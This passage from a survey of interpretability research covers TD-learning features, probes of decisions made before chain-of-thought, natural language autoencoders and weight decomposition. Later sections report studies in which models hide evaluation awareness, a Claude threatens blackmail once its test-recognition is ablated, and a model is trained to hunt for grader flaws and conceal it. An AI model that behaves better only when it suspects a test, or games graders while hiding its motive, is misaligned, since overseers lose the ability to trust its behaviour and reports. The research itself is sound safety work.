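In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for TD errors in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Like a transcoder, a sparse autoencoder turns activations into a list of mostly inactive features, but it uses them to rebuild the same activations instead of predicting an MLP's output. For each task, the researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each of Llama's 80 layers. They then searched for features that rose and fell with the values and errors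 of a Q-learning program, which applies the two formulas above.

In the first task, Llama chose left or right to enter an "Apple" or "Orange" state, which gave no reward, and then chose again for a reward. Each of the 100 runs had 30 rounds, and the choices in the first seven were random. Llama did better than chance and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version performed roughly at chance. A Q-learning model predicted Llama's choices better (error 2,729) than a model based only on immediate rewards (2,864). A model that repeated past actions predicted them worse than chance (5,745).

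One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. Its activation also jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or routes partway through. When they set the feature to zero before each choice, Llama performed worse and behaved less like a Q-learner. Removing the feature least correlated with TD error did not make it behave less like a Q-learner. Setting the TD feature to a large negative value weakened later features' correlations with both the value estimates and the TD errors.

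In the second task, Llama read the moves of Q-learning programs crossing a five-by-five grid and predicted what they would do next. Its predictions of the same moves were worse when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones, so it wasn't only copying the sequence. Setting four TD features to zero made the predictions significantly worse and weakened the value estimates in later layers. Removing control features had little effect on the predictions.

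The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 words in three clusters and predicted the next word. A version of TD learning can estimate how often each word is likely to appear in the near future. Llama's features correlated more strongly with these estimates (0.62) than with a table of which word follows which (0.49). Removing one TD feature reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The best possible score was about 25%, because each word had about four possible successors.

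The interventions are good evidence that Llama uses these features, but the evidence that it performs TD learning is weaker. A correlation of 0.58 means that the TD error accounts for only about a third of the variation in the layer-34 feature, and a more general signal of surprise might also jump when the rewards change. Later value estimates depended on the features, but this doesn't show that Llama multiplies an error by a learning rate and adds the result to an old value. Demircan and colleagues say they have not traced the circuit and their autoencoders work only for the tasks they were trained on.

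Signals of this kind can also appear when the prompt lists no rewards. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found that under 1% of the entries in an activation could be used to predict whether a model would solve a problem. Other entries tracked changes in the model's chance of success as it wrote out its reasoning, and these changes are also TD errors. Zeroing the top 1% of the first kind in one layer of a Qwen model reduced its score on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 37.0%, while zeroing random entries did not lower it. Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary, and it concerns the model's progress on its current problem, not learning from a record of past rewards.

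### Repeat or switch

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a more direct intervention on a reward-driven choice. The researchers gave Claude a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with a single character. Claude chose A when happy and B when sad.

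In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens showed "repeat" and "continuation" at the end of the happy prompt, and "switch" and "change" at the end of the sad prompt. Both prompts named both strategies, so the readout reflected more than the words Claude had read. The researchers then replaced each prompt's strategy in the activations with the other one. After the swap, the happy prompt produced B and the sad prompt produced A.

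This worked example uses a single pair of prompts. It is convincing evidence that a representation of the strategy controlled the choice in those two prompts, but it shows little about learning. The prompt supplied both strategies, and Claude only had to match one to the latest outcome, without estimating how much A or B was worth.

### Copying, staying put and familiar games

Models can also improve over repeated attempts without learning much from the rewards. In October 2026, Kwon, Koh and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by giving models their earlier attempts at a task, each followed by its score. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on two sets of programming problems and on ScienceWorld, a multi-step text game. It improved almost as much when the researchers reversed the scores, randomised them or left them out.

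They also measured how often the model reproduced its worst or best earlier program from a list of ten attempts.

| What the prompt contained | Worst attempt repeated | Best attempt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's score reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True scores, with this attempt listed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

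Seeing a bad attempt made the model more likely to repeat it, even with a low score attached, and telling the model not to imitate its failures barely helped. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model mostly imitates its past attempts and that rewards have only a small effect. Their conclusion fits the results for the worst attempt better than those for the best. Showing the best attempt without scores raised the rate at which the model produced it from 1.1% to 1.8%, and adding the true scores raised it to 3.0%, a larger increase. The attempt's position in the prompt had a larger effect than either showing it or adding scores.

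These results are consistent with the Llama experiments, where random rewards did hurt performance. Llama's tasks had only a few possible actions, and the model could learn which ones earned rewards only from the prompt. By contrast, a model can often judge a program by reading it, so a score adds less information. Kwon and colleagues also didn't test any models known to have more than 100 billion parameters.

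An even simpler strategy is win-stay, lose-shift: repeat a choice after a reward and change it after a loss. Claude's answers to the happy and sad prompts fit this rule exactly. Other models often repeat rewarded choices but rarely switch after losses. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 on bandits with two options. With the least random sampling settings and equally good options, they switched after only 3%, 3% and 9% of losses. They switched about as rarely when one option was better, although Gemini switched after 51% of losses when the sampling was much more random. Win-stay, lose-shift also can't explain Llama's result on the first task, because the first choice never earned an immediate reward.

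It is harder to rule out that Llama recognised a familiar kind of game. The Apple and Orange task is based on a well-known psychology experiment, and Llama's training data may have described similar ones. Llama could then apply a general strategy from training, such as trying each route and keeping the best, and use the prompt only to find out which route gave the most reward. Its choice would still depend on rewards in the prompt. Testing the model on games unlike any in its training data might help show whether it brings its strategy from training or learns it from the prompt.

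### Learning rules that fit in the weights

Researchers have had more success finding a complete learning rule in small transformers. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) gives explicit weights for a two-layer attention network that performs one Q-learning update. The prompt contains the current value estimates, some past actions and rewards, and the actions available next. The first layer uses softmax to compare the next actions, and the second calculates the errors and updates the estimates.

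The first layer only approximates the maximum in the TD formula, using a softmax-weighted average. If two next actions have values of 1 and 0, the true maximum is 1. The average is 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and more than 0.9999 at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the temperature makes the approximation more accurate but training harder. In the researchers' worst-case analysis, halving the temperature multiplies the number of training steps by 32.

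Training such a network on random tasks produced the predicted structure in its weights. But the experiment fixed which tokens could attend to which and used the correct update as the training target. It shows that training can put Q-learning into a transformer's weights, but it doesn't show that learning to predict ordinary text does so.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, give a similar construction for a different learning rule. With suitable weights, a linear attention head can add up the representations yᵢ of N earlier answers in proportion to their scores rᵢ:

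h_out = h + (η/N)(r₁y₁ + r₂y₂ + … + r_N y_N).

This moves the activation h towards high-scoring answers, much as a policy-gradient method changes a model's weights to favour them. They say this shows only what attention can do. In five language models, they found that answers with higher scores in the prompt gained more probability, with rank correlations from 0.44 to 0.74.

When they shuffled the scores, the correlation fell to about zero, which they take as evidence that the numbers cause the effect. That conclusion follows if they compared the changes with the answers' true scores. But if they used the shuffled scores, a model that followed the numbers should still have shown a correlation. They also listed the answers from lowest to highest score, so some of the original correlation may come from position, which had a large effect in Kwon and colleagues' experiment. *Reward Is Enough*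 (2025) reports that some attention heads in a Qwen model attend more to high-reward answers and others to low-reward ones, but this is also only a correlation.

A trained network may not use a textbook algorithm. Fang and Rajan trained a three-layer transformer to find rewards in new grids and mazes from a record of earlier exploration. In the grids, it performed almost perfectly after seeing the reward once, and it took shortcuts missing from the record in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random behaviour. Their analysis found that the network computed intermediate results at earlier tokens and retrieved them when it had to choose, which matched neither standard value learning nor planning with a model of the environment. A Q-learning program can therefore usefully describe Llama's behaviour even if Llama computes its choices in some other way.

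### Longer tasks

Nobody has yet traced a complete reward-learning rule through a large language model's weights, and there is little causal evidence from agents working on long tasks. Kwon and colleagues' ScienceWorld experiment had many steps, but they changed the prompt, not the activations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports interventions on agents' activations just before they acted. A probe could read how strongly an agent favoured one action, but adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action only 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the whole activation at up to 12 reasoning tokens with activations from another run produced that run's action in 20.8% of cases. These agents may have stored the choice elsewhere or spread it over more positions.

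The weights of Mo and colleagues' network are enough to work out how it would update any set of values, but not which action would rank highest in a particular prompt. Researchers found Llama's TD features by running the model on these tasks, and nobody has shown that its weights alone would reveal them. Claude's weights might show that it can repeat or switch its choice, but whether it chose A or B also depended on the history and outcome in the prompt.

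## Decisions and suspicions missing from the written reasoning

Many current language models are reasoning models, trained to write a chain of thought before they answer or act. People who oversee these models often read this reasoning to find out why a model did something. If the activations already determine the choice when the writing starts, the text may only justify that choice.

Three studies from 2026 tested this with probes on the activations just before the reasoning, and their results differed. All three reported AUC (area under the curve). When the choice is whether to use a tool, AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher reading to a random prompt that led to a tool call than to a random prompt that didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

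### Whether to use a tool

A model connected to tools, such as a weather service, must decide for each request whether to call one. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied this decision in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Before the first word of reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The scores dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's early reading agreed with its final one over 80% of the time.

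The researchers then steered the models by taking the average activation before a tool call, subtracting the average before a response without one, and adding a multiple of the difference to the models' activations. The table shows how many of 100 decisions changed in each direction at the strongest setting.

| Model and benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
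| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

(The abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%.) A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

When steering changed a model's decision, the model often gave reasons for the new one. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen normally explained that it couldn't. Under steering, it reasoned that the user might want the volume control, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified Qwen's responses on When2Call. They agreed on 58 of the cases where steering had induced a tool call, and classified 53 of these as inventing facts or user intentions to justify the call.

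This is good evidence that the direction influences tool use, but weaker evidence that the model had decided beforehand, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reasoning and response. Changing only the activations before the reasoning would more directly test whether the model had already decided.

Their results with Qwen's reasoning switched off also complicate the idea that the model decides early. On When2Call, the same steering induced a tool call in only 29% of cases, compared with 62% with reasoning on. If the reasoning merely justified a decision the model had already made, switching it off should have mattered less. Perhaps the vector had more effect with reasoning on because it acted on hundreds of extra tokens, each of which influenced the next.

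### Why a readable leaning may not be a decision

A probe can also predict a decision by reading something about the prompt that makes the decision likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suitable tool was available in 90% of the prompts that led to a tool call and in 10% of those that didn't. A probe that detected only whether a suitable tool was available would have an AUC of

0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.9,

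where the second term counts ties as half. The model would have understood the request, which it has to do before it can reason about it, but the reasoning could still determine what it did.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, argue that models often settle on an answer before writing any reasoning. They tested five instruction-tuned models, none of them reasoning models, on four yes-or-no tasks. One task was to spot anachronisms, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. The table shows results for a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. For the last two columns, the researchers took 50 correct answers per task and replaced the original reasoning with an ellipsis or with reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer.

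| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe before reasoning | Answers changed by ellipsis | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

The model didn't need written reasoning for the anachronisms task, and the probe could predict its answers almost perfectly. Yet wrong reasoning changed 70% of them, so the model's early answer could still change. On sports, the probe scored 0.956 even though replacing the model's reasoning with an ellipsis changed half its answers. That was unusual, since the ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. In all five models, the probe did worst on logical deduction,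 where written reasoning usually helped a lot.

Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering along a random orthogonal direction. One model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Another correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

Cox and colleagues take cases like the limes as evidence that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. But they acknowledge that they may have changed the answer directly, because they also steered the tokens that gave it. Some of the steering probably also damaged the models' reasoning in general. In a random sample of 200 wrong answers they induced, a judge model found 108 with both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

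The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The probes were much less accurate on every task except anachronisms, where they still scored above 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect compared with the random direction, even on anachronisms. The researchers suspect reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text. The steering method may also have been unsuitable for GPT-OSS, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering experiments because they thought this design required a different technique.

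### Whether to speak

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a decision forming during the reasoning. Mendi and Bent gave Qwen3-8B part of a group conversation and asked it to decide whether to speak, for example to correct a factual error, or stay silent.

Before the reasoning, the probe scored 0.664, and a simple classifier that saw only the words of the prompt scored 0.631. The difference is well within the margins of error. The probe still did no better than this classifier a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but it scored 0.976 at the end. The flat scores before the end suggest that the model made its decision late, although they are based on only 196 examples. The final score alone doesn't show this, because the activations could contain a conclusion that the model had already written down.

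Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to give its decision immediately. On this version, a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the words alone. This shows that a probe can find this kind of decision when the model has made one, although a high score was expected because the model had to produce its decision from those same activations.

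Cutting the reasoning off halfway to test whether it mattered changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing all of it with neutral filler changed 40.3%. The 12.6-percentage-point difference suggests the content of the first half had a modest influence. But much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format, since the original model chose to speak almost every time when it had no reasoning. A similar disruption could help explain why the ellipsis changed so many of Gemma's answers about sports.

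The three sets of results may differ mainly because the tasks differ. Whether a model has a suitable tool is often clear from the request, and recalling one fact is enough to identify the iPhone. Whether to interrupt a conversation is less clear-cut, and a logical deduction takes several steps.

Mendi and Bent found that the early decision looked easier to read when they mixed different kinds of conversation, because a probe could succeed by detecting the kind of conversation. They therefore trained and tested their probes on one kind at a time. The BFCL experiment mixed requests that had irrelevant tools with straightforward requests from another part of the benchmark, so a probe could have benefited from similar differences.

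It seems likely that models often lean towards a choice before they write anything, especially when the question is easy, but that their reasoning can still change it.

### Turning activations into sentences

A model's activations may also represent something about its situation that it never writes down, such as that a scenario is probably a safety test. Researchers call this unverbalized evaluation awareness. It matters because a model may behave better when it detects a test than it does in real use.

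To look for it with a probe, researchers have to decide in advance what the probe should detect. The Jacobian lens avoids this but gives only a list of single words. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that describes an activation in sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

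1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error |h − ĥ|², and rewards the verbalizer for paragraphs that lead to a small error.

The researchers measure success by

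1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The training objective doesn't require the paragraphs to be readable or even true. Some early NLAs wrote garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers largely avoided this by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

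### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and rigged its calculator to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this explanation.

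The team also used NLAs on a test in which Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model chose not to blackmail the engineer, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. The NLA's explanation included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each response. A grading model flagged a response if any of its 50 explanations indicated awareness of a test. The share of flagged responses exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

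| Type of transcript | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal coding sessions | 4% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

The figures for the two evaluations and for claude.ai come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The 4% is two of 50 coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

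Flagging a whole response because of one explanation could produce many false alarms. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly indicated awareness, and the errors were independent, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of responses with 50 explanations each (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low rate on claude.ai suggests such errors are rarer than this in ordinary conversations.

The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than Opus 4.6 wrote about it. One reason is that the 50 tokens examined are a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. But the researchers found no sign of awareness even in explanations for tokens right next to the model's statements about being tested.

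### Three checks and two edits

Nobody can directly observe how strongly a model represents that it is being tested, so the researchers made changes that should strengthen or weaken that representation and checked whether the NLA results moved in the expected direction.

- **Real use:** the flagged rates were higher on many evaluations than in real use, as the table shows.
- **Steering:** the researchers added or subtracted a direction taken from prompts that told the model it was undergoing testing. On all six evaluations, adding it raised the rate of flagged responses and subtracting it lowered the rate.
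- **Realism:** they had Claude rewrite the prompts from 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on each, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Together, these results are fairly good evidence that NLAs detect something related to evaluation awareness. The steering result is less independent than the others, because the added direction presumably remains in the activations that the NLA describes. The researchers also caution that the rates are useful only for comparisons, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

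Researchers can test whether an explanation is causally relevant by editing it. The reconstructor turns the original and edited texts into activations, and the difference between them gives a steering vector. For the couplet about the carrot, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words to match. When they steered Opus 4.6 at the newline, about half of its lines changed as intended, though some were clumsy.

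In another experiment, a hidden system message contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers led to a penalty, and steered the model with the difference at one token of the system message. This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did.

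This is better evidence that the model was using the information than the explanation alone, because the edit changed only the description of the reward and didn't name the answer. But the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment was also about a reward, so it doesn't show that evaluation awareness affects behaviour.

### When the explanation is false

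NLA explanations often contain false claims about the text the model has read. The explanation for the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention.

A false detail can still help the reconstructor if it suggests the right subject. For example, the name of the wrong Korean source could help it reconstruct an activation about Korean history. The researchers found some support for this by deleting claims one at a time. On average, removing true claims hurt the reconstruction most, and removing false but related claims hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. However, the differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

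Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and check important findings with other methods. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training of the same kind may not solve the problem.

These tests checked explanations against the text, so they can't show how often an NLA is wrong about a model's suspicions or intentions. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer from signs of a shutdown and an affair that the scenario is a test, even if the original model hadn't. It receives only one activation, which limits such inferences but doesn't prevent them.

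### Removing the signs of a test

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) provides causal evidence about evaluation awareness. It describes a version of the blackmail test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. The Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. It also showed "leverage" and "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in this scenario, unlike some earlier Claude models.

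The researchers then ablated the lens patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", and reran the test. This time the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic suggests that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

This is more direct evidence than the NLA results, because the researchers changed the representation and the behaviour changed with it. However, the ablation could have affected more than the model's awareness of a test. Removing many lens patterns at once severely damages multi-step reasoning, and even a smaller ablation might weaken the model's judgement about blackmail. The result would be more convincing if removing a similar number of unrelated patterns left the behaviour unchanged. It also comes from one artificial scenario, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude would behave badly in real use.

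### Missing from the text, present in the weights

A suspicion missing from the chain of thought can still come from mechanisms in the model's weights, like the "halfway" that Claude didn't write when it counted to five.

In one experiment, researchers deliberately misaligned a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku by training it to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. The training put this tendency into the weights, but the model's answers didn't reveal the motive. An automated auditor with an NLA identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded in under 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

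The NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the supposed flaws. But the auditor still had to question the model and apply the NLA to the resulting activations.

Someone with only the weights might find components that respond to signs of a test, or that favour calling a tool when one fits the request. They would also need the scenario itself to predict whether Claude would treat it as a test. None of these experiments shows that someone could tell from the weights alone which kinds of scenario Claude would treat as tests, or whether doing so would change its behaviour.

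## What can be read from the weights alone

In most of the cases so far, researchers ran a model on chosen prompts and then looked for the components behind its behaviour. The advantage of reading the weights first is that a rule found there would also cover prompts nobody has tried. This approach worked for induction heads in a two-layer model, but it is much harder in a full language model, partly because nothing marks where one mechanism in a weight matrix ends and another begins.

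### One matrix, many ways to split it

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices uvᵀ. Each one maps an input x to u(v·x), reading along the direction v and writing along the direction u.

The two-by-two identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, can be written as a sum of two parts in more than one way. One part can copy the first number and the other the second. Alternatively, one part can read and write along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1), each multiplied by a half.

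If the input is always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split gives the simpler description, because each input uses only one part. If the input is always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second split is simpler for the same reason. The matrix doesn't show which inputs it will receive. The rest of the network's weights might help, but in practice researchers find out by running text through the model.

### Removing unused parts in the most damaging way

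Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. It looks for a split in which the model needs few parts for any given input, and in which removing the others really makes no difference. The model's own weights stay fixed while the method learns the parts:

1. Write each weight matrix as W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ, where Δ is a remainder that training keeps small.
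2. Run text through the model. A second network uses the activations to estimate how much the model needs each part c at each token, as a number g_c from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).
3. Multiply each part by a number m_c, which can be anything from g_c to 1. A part with g_c = 1 has to stay as it is, while a part with g_c = 0 can stay, shrink or disappear.
4. Search for the values of m_c that change the model's output most, and adjust the parts and the estimates to make that change smaller. Do the same with random values of m_c.
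5. Penalise high values of g_c, with an extra penalty for parts that the model needs on many tokens.

The search in step 4 is the adversarial check. Suppose one part adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both could seem unnecessary. The search would find that removing only one changes the score by 5, so the method has to count both as needed.

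The check also rules out decompositions that have a separate part for every training text, each designed to give the right output on that text. Such a decomposition would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model produces them. It would fail the check because the search can switch the parts for other texts back on, which would ruin the output.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, had used only random removals, and had tested them only on toy models.

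### Ten thousand parts in a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the newer method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They left out the table of token vectors, which holds more than half of the parameters, and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token.

The number of parts in use hardly changed when the researchers made between half and four times as many available, whereas transcoders of different sizes used most of their capacity. The stable number is encouraging because it suggests that the number of parts depends more on the model than on the method's settings.

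The parts don't reproduce the model perfectly. The prediction error rose only from 2.71 to 2.72 with all of them switched on, but it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the needed parts on. That is about the same error as the original model had after 8% to 12% of its training.

A longer search also defeats the check. The researchers measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching to 25 after 160. They think the method should do considerably better than this, though they don't want complete robustness, because a determined search can add up tiny, meaningless effects from many parts.

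### One computation spread over several heads

In the model's second layer, one attention head attends mostly to the previous token, like the first head in an induction circuit. Several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, though less strongly. The decomposition linked much of this behaviour to one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix, both of which span the heads.

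For each head, the researchers calculated how strongly the two parts interact when the tokens are τ positions apart:

strength = s_q s_k |v_q| |v_k| (u_qᵀ R_τ u_k).

The subscripts q and k stand for the query part and the key part, and R_τ is a fixed rotation that the model uses to represent distance. Everything in this formula comes from the weights except the signs s_q and s_k, which record whether each part usually reads a positive or a negative value. The researchers had to run the model on text to get these signs.

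In several heads, the interaction was strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query parts had very little effect. Someone inspecting the heads one at a time could have found the strongest one and missed that others contributed to the same behavior.

Explaining a complete prediction takes many more parts. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing ">" a probability of 0.547. The researchers found 14 parts that could predict the bracket by themselves, but the prediction failed completely when a search could switch other parts back on. When the text ended at "u", an account built to withstand such a search had 162 parts. Even these accounts show only which parts influence which others, not the functions that combine them, so nobody could calculate the output from them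 without the model.

### Editing a part by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour by editing one part. This part, in the third layer's MLP, responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They replaced the direction it writes with the one that raises the score of the letter "o", after which the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

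For comparison, the researchers trained a small set of added weights to do the same thing as their hand edit. With 947 training examples, the added weights had fewer side effects than the hand edit. With ten examples, they had fewer side effects on the surrounding text but more on text in general. The researchers describe their example as cherry-picked, since the model happened to have several parts devoted to emoticons. The example is still better evidence than a plausible label, because they used their understanding of the part to predict what a new version would do.

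The finished parts consist only of weights, but the method can't find them from the weights alone. It runs text through the model throughout training and needs activations again to estimate which parts matter for a new prompt.

### Parts of the name circuit, and one matrix in Qwen

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues linked the parts of a matrix more directly to activations. Their method learns the parts together with a set of activation features, and switches each part on only when its matching feature is active. It trains the parts to reproduce the output of their own matrix, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues compared the model's final outputs, which give a less direct signal about a matrix deep inside a large model.

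To test whether the parts were interpretable, the researchers showed a language model four examples on which a part was active and one from a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

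These figures come from a single matrix in each model, which in Qwen was the output matrix of one attention layer. So the method can find interpretable parts inside a model with 8 billion parameters, but nobody has used it to decompose a whole model of that size. The comparison with the older method is also narrow, though the difference on the two larger models is big.

Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts and used them to re-examine the circuit that picks "Mary". In one of its induction heads, a query part responds to names and a key part responds to words that follow names. Deleting this pair from the weights suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. Deleting another pair had a similar effect in one of the heads that steer the model away from the repeated name.

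The researchers could also follow the signal from one head to the next by checking whether the direction one part writes aligns with the direction a later part reads. They multiplied this alignment by a measure of how much the two parts were active together on real text, so the calculation again needed data.

The method had no information about the circuit during training, which makes its agreement with earlier work more convincing. But that work had already identified which heads to examine and roughly what to look for. The method also found a part for "word after a name", although the mechanism seemed to need something more specific, such as "word after John". The decomposition therefore adds detail to a known circuit but is weaker evidence that someone could have discovered the circuit this way.

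### What a feature's connections can reveal

Transcoders offer another route into the weights. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, start from a formula for how much one transcoder feature contributes to a later one at the same token:

contribution = a × (d · e).

An earlier feature contributes a(d · e) to a later feature, where a is the earlier feature's activation, d is the direction it writes and e is the direction the later feature reads. The dot product d · e is the same for every prompt, while a depends on the text. If d · e is 0.8, the contribution is 4 when a is 5 and zero when the earlier feature is inactive.

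The first method, WeightLens, uses only the fixed part of the formula to find what a feature responds to. It compares the feature's reading direction with the table of token vectors and with the directions written by earlier features. It keeps only unusually strong matches, since many weaker ones are noise. Finally, it runs each candidate token through the model and discards any that don't activate the feature.

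At least one candidate passed this test for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The resulting descriptions were about as good as those based on large collections of activating text, and often clearer, but they tended to miss other inputs that activated the same feature.

The shares were lowest in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where many features depend on context. For these, the researchers use a second method, CircuitLens, which traces an activation back through the attention heads to the words that caused it. CircuitLens showed that one Gemma feature, which is active on many unrelated nouns, responds to things the text has already mentioned or introduces with words like "the" or "this". No list of tokens could express that rule, because the same noun can be new in one text and already mentioned in another.

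WeightLens may be less useful for predicting choices that depend on the situation, because it works best on features that respond to particular tokens, and such choices presumably rely more on features that respond to context. It also needs a transcoder, which researchers must train on the model's activations.

### Are ordinary neurons readable already?

Transcoders and parameter decomposition are both based on the assumption that a network's own units are too tangled to study directly. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from Goodfire, where several of the researchers behind parameter decomposition also work.

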